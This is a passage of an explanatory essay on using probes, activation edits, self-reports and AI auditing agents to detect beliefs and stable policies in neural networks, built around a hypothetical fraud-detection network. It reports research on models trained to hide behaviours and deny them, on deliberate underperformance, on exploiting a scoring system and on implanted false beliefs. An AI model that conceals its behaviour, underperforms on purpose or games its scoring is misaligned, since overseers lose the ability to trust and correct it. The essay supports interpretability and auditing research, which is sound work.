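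Later work complicates this result. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and followed the effect from trial to trial. At first, the monkeys were biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80–100% when the other was.

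The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by the 500th, even though the neurons were still silent. In three of the monkeys it also weakened from one session to the next. Other neurons had presumably taken over. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect weaker and compensation faster. LIP therefore probably contributes to these decisions, although monkeys can learn to make them without much of it.

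The first experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a network uses information just because a probe can read it accurately. If intervening on that information has no effect, the network may still use it, and the second experiment is a reason to keep that possibility open. A network with frozen weights can't learn to compensate over hundreds of separate runs, but it may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy changes nothing.

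Harding's test for use takes this into account. Researchers change the activations to remove information about a property, leave everything else as it was, and see whether performance gets worse. The simplest way to remove what a linear probe reads is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along its direction:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the earlier example, this changes the activations from (1.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8). This makes w·h′ zero, and the probe's output falls from 0.82 to 0.38, which is much less certain. But a second probe with w = (1, 2) and b = 0 would give 0.88 both before and after the change. If the rest of the network reads the activations as the second probe does, the change has removed no information it uses. Harding therefore requires the change to make every successful probe less certain, as long as the probe plausibly reads the activations the way the rest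 of the network does.

It is also difficult to remove information about one property without affecting others, because the same activations carry information about many properties. If fraudulent payments tend to be large, removing information about fraud may remove some information about size. The network might then hold fewer payments because it has lost information about their size. A separate probe for size would help detect this.

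### Editing the board

Researchers can also replace information instead of removing it. Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They could decode the positions of the discs from its activations, although the network had never received a picture of the board. When they edited the activations to change the decoded board, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board.

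If editing a network's activations makes its predictions fit a different Othello board, that is much stronger evidence that the network uses the edited information than a drop in performance would be. In Othello, a player must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of their own, so changing the colour of one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. Random damage to the network would make its predictions worse, but would be very unlikely to make them fit a particular different board.

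It is harder to test whether a network uses a belief. The rules of Othello determine which moves should follow from an edited board, but the behaviour that follows from a belief depends on the network's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model both to tell the truth and to deceive, and that its output would be quite different in the two cases. If researchers edited the payment network's activations to represent a payment as fraudulent, they would expect it to hold the payment, but this assumes that the network is trying to prevent fraud.

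### From content to attitude

A network may represent and use content without believing it. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system that represented "Kill humans" and in one that represented "Don't kill humans". Even when researchers have identified a complete proposition, it could be the object of a belief, a desire or a supposition. The payment network might represent "this payment is fraudulent" because it has reached that conclusion, because the customer's email denies it, or because someone has asked what would happen if it were true.

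Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation. Each is a matter of degree. The examples in the last column apply them to the payment network.

| Criterion | What it requires | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the network should know the answer. | Obvious frauds and obviously genuine payments get the right readings. |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording. | "This is fraud" and "this is not fraud" get opposite readings. |
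| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects. | A direction found with restaurants also works with hairdressers. |
| Use | The representation guides the output as a belief should. | Shifting the reading towards fraud leads to more holds. |

The early truth probes met the accuracy criterion on positive sentences but failed the coherence criterion on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly because it is useful to researchers. A network could encode truth differently for each subject, in which case a single probe would miss most of it.

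These criteria would help rule out a supposition. If someone asked the payment network to suppose that every payment from Leeds was fraudulent, the reading for those payments might rise and affect what the network wrote. But the reading would be wrong about many obviously genuine payments, and it should fall again when the network returned to real decisions.

A belief that the network attributes to somebody else raises a similar problem. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not admit it. They then tested whether probes ranked the correct answer above the one the character believed. On Llama, four of the earlier probes did this nearly perfectly, two were modestly better than chance, and one always ranked the character's answer higher. Someone using one of the weaker probes could mistake the character's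 belief for the model's.

Most of these tests involve falsehoods that researchers asked for. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) also tested detectors on 13 models that had learned hidden beliefs in training. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by looking for them in that reasoning.

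### Why a constant policy is hard to probe

A belief about a payment changes from one payment to the next, but a decision policy may stay the same across thousands of payments. This difference creates two problems for a probe.

The network's decisions are the wrong labels for training a probe to find its policy. A probe trained to predict whether the network will hold a payment will learn whatever makes a hold more likely, which includes strong evidence of fraud as well as a demanding standard of proof. In the drift-diffusion model's terms, it measures the decision variable, not the bound. To find a direction for the policy, researchers have to vary the evidence and the standard independently. The probe's reading should change with the standard and stay level when only the evidence changes.

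Second, a probe trained on a single network can't detect a perfectly stable policy in its weights. If the network applies the same standard in every context, the label never changes, so the activations can't carry information about it. Latent state-trait theory has the same problem when the people studied are identical. A network may therefore have a cautious policy even if the probe finds no direction for caution. If the probe does find one, the network's caution varies at least somewhat with the context.

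Researchers can create the variation themselves. They might use instructions or examples to make the network more or less demanding, find the direction along which its activations change, and then measure its activations along that direction when it has no special instructions. This measurement would be useful only if the same direction controlled the network's ordinary caution. The probes that turned out to detect obedience are a reason to doubt that it does until someone has tested it.

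### One reading and the rest of the conversation

Even a perfect reading of an attitude describes only one moment. Williams and colleagues call the internal activity that carries a representation's content its vehicle. The vehicle can be far more stable than the content. A thermometer uses the same scale for years while the temperature changes every hour. Similarly, an LIP neuron may respond to evidence for the same target all day, although each leaning it helps to represent lasts only seconds.

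If a probe can use the same direction in activation space to detect an attitude across thousands of conversations, that is evidence that the network represents the attitude in the same way each time. The stability of the attitude itself depends on the readings along that direction, which could change with every token.

There is evidence that the way a network represents a property can change too. von Klinski and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's representations of truth can drift very far during a conversation, and Lu and colleagues found that models talking to emotionally vulnerable users can drift away from their usual assistant character and give harmful advice. If a probe's reading for caution falls during a long conversation, the network may have become less cautious, or the direction the probe measures may have stopped tracking caution.

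A single probe reading can reveal little about later decisions. Suppose a network is always either cautious or hasty, and has a 98% chance of staying in the same state from one payment to the next. If a perfect probe finds it cautious at the 10th payment, the chance that it is cautious is 98% at the 11th payment, 83% at the 20th and only 56% at the 60th. For a second network with a 99.9% chance of staying in the same state, the chance at the 60th payment would be 95%. The two networks would look almost identical over the first few payments.

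Standing attitudes are inactive most of the time, so a probe reading that disappears doesn't prove the attitude was a passing one either. Researchers have to bring the subject up again to find out whether the attitude is gone or only inactive.

When a language model processes a new token, it can draw on the activations it computed for earlier ones. A rule about large payments might be readable at the token where it appeared and absent from the tokens of an unrelated question, yet still affect the decision when a large payment arrives. A probe that looked only at the latest token would miss the rule for most of the conversation.

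Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's beliefs must be stable over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation. They are more hesitant to require stability during training, when the weights change.

The experiment with characters provides some evidence of stability across contexts. Llama's activations still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones when researchers instructed it to be a flat-earther. This suggests that the model still represented the difference while playing a role that rejected the correct answers. But the researchers supplied the correct answers in these cases, each conversation had only one question, and the beliefs concerned settled facts that had probably appeared many times in the training data. A preference or a standard of proof might be much easier to displace.

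### Testing for stability with a probe

To show that the payment network has a stable cautious policy, researchers should find one direction in its activations and keep it fixed while testing it in other contexts. They might find it using payments to restaurants, then test it on payments to suppliers, on new wordings, and on conversations in which the customer is rude or in a hurry. If they trained a new probe for each context, high accuracy everywhere would show that the activations always contained information about caution, but each probe might be detecting a different property.

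The researchers would then need readings over whole conversations. Chalmers describes a long-term goal he calls "thought logging", a record of all the most relevant attitudes in a system over time. A log of one attitude is more realistic. The researchers could record the reading at every payment for several hundred payments, with some unrelated questions in between. Every 20 payments or so, they could insert a few cases that directly measure how much evidence the network requires. If the reading and the measured requirement both fell, the network would have become less cautious. If only the reading fell, the direction would no longer be tracking the network's caution.

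The readings should also predict later choices better than the visible conversation does. Suppose a model given only the network's earlier decisions predicts the 60th decision correctly 80% of the time. If adding the probe's reading from the 10th payment leaves this at 80%, the reading may just be another record of what the network has already done. An improvement to 88% would suggest that the activations contained information about its future behaviour that its earlier choices didn't show. The payments in between should vary, so that the prediction doesn't depend on similar cases recurring.

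Finally, the researchers should push the activations towards haste only while the network judges the 10th payment, keeping the push within the range of readings that occur naturally. If the network released the 10th payment more often but behaved normally from the 11th, the direction would affect its choices only briefly. If it stayed hasty, the researchers could give it the same text again without the push. Continued haste would mean that the text was sustaining the change, perhaps because the network was following its own earlier hasty decision. A return to caution would suggest that the altered activations from the 10th payment had still been affecting later decisions.

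If the weights sustain a policy, the probe's reading and the amount of evidence the network requires should both return to their earlier levels after such a push ends. This should hold for pushes at different points in many separate conversations.

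## Networks given a known policy

Researchers who estimate the height of a monkey's decision bound from choices or recordings have no independent figure to check their estimate against. With a network, they can install a known policy. They might train the payment network to require strong evidence before it releases money, mix it with networks that had no such training, and ask colleagues to work out which is which. They can then count how often each method finds the policy and how often it reports one that isn't there.

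Training a network to follow a known policy is the most direct test of the methods, but the network may learn something other than the intended policy. Researchers have to check the network's choices to confirm that it learned the policy before concluding that a method missed it.

### Assigned weights and reported weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, installed policies made of numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

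score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −40, and two condos are otherwise identical. One has values of 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, so it scores 40. The other has 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 36. He chooses the first, although it is much larger than he would like.

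These weights are a decision policy because they fix how much each attribute counts in every choice between condos. The character's name determines which set of weights applies, so each model had to learn a conditional policy with 100 branches.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the examples. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers estimated the weights that best explained those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the policies well, though not perfectly.

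Next, the researchers told the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because the conversations contained none.

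With a correlation of 0.54, the reports are informative but far from precise. If weights and reports both followed bell curves, someone who used the reports to guess which of two random attributes had the larger weight would be right about 68% of the time.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to 0.80, the best result so far for people reporting their own weights. After the training, the correlation also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had installed, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this gain may come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving negative weights more readily. Common sense may also help, since the models relied on their own ideas of what a character like Jean Valjean would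 want in a breakfast cereal.

### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow a cruder policy. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a series of choices between a risky option and a safe one in many invented scenarios. A typical choice might be between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller reward for certain. The model always had to take the same kind of option, but no label indicated which option was risky. When Betley and colleagues later asked a model trained on risky choices about its predisposition, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to an example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

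According to that paper, the result requires privileged access, meaning the model draws on information about its own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about both this experiment and their own. They point out that training on risky choices might also teach a model the habit of describing itself as risky, without any introspection.

Wang and colleagues' experiments make this second explanation more plausible. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same task by adding a small set of adjustable weights to one layer, then measured what those weights added to the activations. The addition pointed in almost the same direction everywhere, even on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, so training had in effect given the model a constant push. For a model trained on safe choices, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers left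 the weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector, the steered model also described itself accurately. A push towards a general concept of risk could make a model choose gambles and also make it more likely to produce the word "risky", even if the model never examined its choices.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment on another model, which described itself accurately in every test response, again with a single vector. They also trained models to write insecure code, and those models usually described their code as insecure. But the vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and swapping them produced accurate descriptions only 10–22% of the time. We might expect the vectors to have more in common if models had one general ability to report on themselves.

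For the payment network's owners, whether a report changes with the policy matters more than where the report came from. A report that is a by-product of training could persist after the policy changes, so if later training made the network hasty again, it might still describe itself as cautious.

### What self-report adds, and where it fails

An open question can reveal a policy that no behavioural test would trigger. The owners could ask the payment network whether it treats any payments differently, and in principle its answer might mention the new currencies that no test had included.

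Conditional policies seem harder for a model to report than unconditional ones. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in its instructions. It followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had more success with this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training.

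Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, show that a model's self-report can diverge completely from its behavior. They steered four open models during two games, one with cards and one with balloons, in which continuing can win more but risks a loss. They applied the same steering while the models filled in two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range produced by steering in random directions.

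Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 corresponding combinations with games. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. Combining the two kinds of direction with opposite signs made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model.

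These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that a single vector changed both their model's choices and its self-descriptions. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues optimised their vector on many scenarios that had little in common except risk, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues built theirs from choices in a single game. A vector from one game may encode something like "turn over more cards", which has no bearing on a question about skydiving. The questions also differed. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is closer to the training task than a questionnaire about hobbies and investments.

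### Implanting a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, installed beliefs instead of policies. They tried three ways of making Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. The first was an instruction, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was a direct edit of the weights that store a fact. The third was further training on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as though the claim were true.

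One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested generality with tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested resistance to challenge by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They tested internal similarity with probes for truth.

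| Test | Instruction | Direct edit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often not | Rarely | Usually, unless it is absurd |
| Ordinary truth probe reads it as true | Usually | Less often | Usually, unless it is absurd |
| No probe can tell it from real knowledge | No | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

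For the last row, the researchers used a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but a difference in activations doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. One probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

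These tests distinguish a standing belief from a cued answer by removing the cue. A model that has only learned to complete "Cakes bake at" with "450°F" would not be expected to mention high temperatures when answering a question about kitchen safety. A model that does mention them is more like Kai, who remembered the news about Pluto when his son's textbook contradicted it. Arguing with the model then tests whether it can support the claim. The training documents included supporting details, and models trained on them often gave arguments for the claim when challenged.

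Generality alone doesn't show that a policy is stable, because the instructed model also passed that test. An instruction stays in the context throughout the conversation, so it acts as a cue for every question. The challenges exposed the difference, although for the instructed model they partly measured which of two conflicting instructions it would follow.

Some models gave mixed results. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with Juliet, reporting both dispositions makes more sense than choosing between them.

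A belief can also pass many of these tests without being in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about some 10,000 false claims, putting each claim in a marked place in the prompt before its document. They then put claims the model had never seen in the same place. On simple questions, the model acted on the new claim without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It also reasoned from most kinds of claim nearly as often as models trained on documents about that one claim, though it abandoned the claim more easily when a user pushed back. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more readable in its activations for these claims than for true ones.

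The weights of this model hold a rule, "treat whatever is in the marked place as known", but the belief lasts only as long as the prompt. Generality and internal similarity therefore don't show that a belief will last into the next conversation. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this makes their measure harder to trust. An owner who trains a network to pass a test of caution likewise makes that test harder to trust.

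### Searching for a trained-in objective

In the experiments so far, researchers knew what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator could find a hidden behaviour without being told what it was. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They then trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

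The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words were already fixed | 51.6% |
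| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model generated many different inputs. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the investigator used them too little or badly. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but overall they never matched the best of the other tools.

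In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four human teams also found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, returned to self-report. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one set of additional weights that made each model describe its own behaviour. An investigator using these weights on the AuditBench models succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The advantage may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool.

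The added weights also made a copy of the model with the scoring objective admit to 16 of 52 behaviours, up from 2. Training had directly instilled 15 of these, and the model had generalised to the other one, but it never stated the objective that connected them. Similarly, an owner could learn that the payment network holds payments from restaurants, bars and cafés without learning whether it has a strict standard of proof or a low opinion of the catering trade.

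A single report of deliberate underperformance is weak evidence, because such reports also occur for models that don't underperform deliberately. For two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of responses mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour. If one network in 20 underperforms deliberately, one such response raises the probability that a given network does so from 5% to only about 10%.

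### The same caution from training, an instruction and steering

Suppose the payment network's owners make three cautious copies of it. They train the first on examples of careful decisions. They tell the second, at the start of each conversation, to require strong evidence before releasing money. They steer the third by adding a "caution" direction to its activations at every payment. They adjust the copies until all three hold the same payments in an ordinary test.

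The copies should behave differently in four further tests. In this table, "tested" means researchers have run a closely similar experiment, and "reasoned" means the prediction rests on argument alone.

| Test | Trained copy | Instructed copy | Steered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, with no instruction or steering | Still cautious (tested with attribute weights and risky choices) | Back to normal (reasoned) | Back to normal (reasoned) |
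| A customer's demand for haste | Mostly still cautious (tested with beliefs) | Often gives way (tested with beliefs) | Partly cautious while the steering is on (reasoned) |
| A new kind of task, such as approving refunds | Cautious if the training was varied (reasoned) | Cautious if the wording is general (tested with beliefs) | Often not cautious (tested with risk-taking games) |
| Removal of the caution direction | Much less cautious (reasoned) | Somewhat less cautious (reasoned) | No longer cautious (reasoned) |

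The predictions for the fresh conversation hardly need testing, because only the trained copy has weights that differ from the original network's.

The second row relies on Slocum and colleagues' finding that beliefs from documents survived challenges that beliefs from instructions did not. Caution may not work the same way. A stable policy should withstand a customer's demand for haste, but an instruction from the owners is a good reason to change. The researchers should test the trained copy with both, because if it speeds up only for the owners, it may have the conditional policy "be careful unless the owners say otherwise".

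Kocielnik and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on new tasks. The directions they derived from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one game to the other. A caution direction that the owners found using payments might likewise have almost no effect on refunds. For the trained copy, the nearest evidence is that implanted beliefs spread from documents to code and estimates. But a belief about baking has obvious consequences for an oven, whereas a network that is strict about payments need not be strict about refunds.

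Removing everything along the caution direction can take out more than steering added. Suppose the original network's activations have an average reading of 0.5 along that direction, and steering adds 2. Removal lowers the reading from 2.5 to 0, below the original level, so the network may become hastier than it was before steering. The owners should either apply the same removal to the original network as a control or set the reading to 0.5 instead of 0. Kocielnik and colleagues encountered a related problem when they removed directions linked to superficial features, such as response format, from the activations. The steering effect on self-report collapsed, but the answers of unsteered models also shifted.

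Removing the direction should make the trained copy much less cautious if training has the effect of adding a constant vector, as it did for Wang and colleagues. They showed that adding the extracted vector to an untrained model could reproduce the effect of training, but not that subtracting it from a trained model eliminates the effect. Training could also produce caution in more than one way. For the instructed copy, removing the direction at a single layer may change little, because later layers can attend to the instruction again.

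The distinction between training and steering is partly one of convenience. If a layer computes Wx + b, where W and b are weights, adding a steering vector v gives Wx + (b + v). Always-on steering is therefore the same as changing b. Someone who received the network with v built in could call its caution a stable policy for the same reasons as in the trained copy, though it would be a narrow policy if the caution did not extend to refunds.

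### Installed policies may be too easy to find

The main objection to this research is that installed policies may be simpler than those that arise in ordinary training. A network that becomes cautious after seeing millions of varied examples might have no single direction for caution, and its policy might be too complex to describe briefly.

There is good evidence for this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 narrowly trained models with those of their original models. The differences revealed the subject of the training even on unrelated text, and they masked the traces of ordinary chat training. Sheshadri and colleagues list the same weakness as a limitation of their own models.

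An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues gives similar evidence. Their added weights made models report two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviours were new. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the base model while the researchers trained the added weights. The behaviours were installed in both cases, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method finds natural ones. The results suggest that the method detects recent changes better than long-standing habits, but an owner who wants to know a network's stable policies needs to find the habits.

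Researchers can make the test harder by mixing unrelated data into the training, and *Narrow Finetuning* recommends using as much as possible while keeping the behaviour. The training method also affects how hard the test is. In AuditBench, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average when the behaviour came from documents and the training against confession was weaker, but in only 22.2% when the behaviour came from demonstrations and that training was stronger. The objection is therefore weaker against a method that works on many kinds of installed policy.

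Another reply is that some of the methods also work on preferences nobody installed. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models on reports of their preferences, accuracy improved about as much for the models' own preferences as for the assigned ones. They could check this because a model's choices between cereals reveal how much weight it gives each attribute well enough to score its reports. No comparable check would exist for a policy that affects behavior only in rare emergencies.

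Installed policies can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal what they did, while a network that became cautious by accident has had no training to hide it. A method could therefore do better elsewhere than its success rate on installed policies suggests, although that rate probably overstates the performance of methods that compare activations before and after training.

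When a probe is tested on a network given a known policy, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. The payment network's owners might add examples of caution to a large and varied training set and confirm that the network has become stricter. If a probe misses that change, they have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in the original network.
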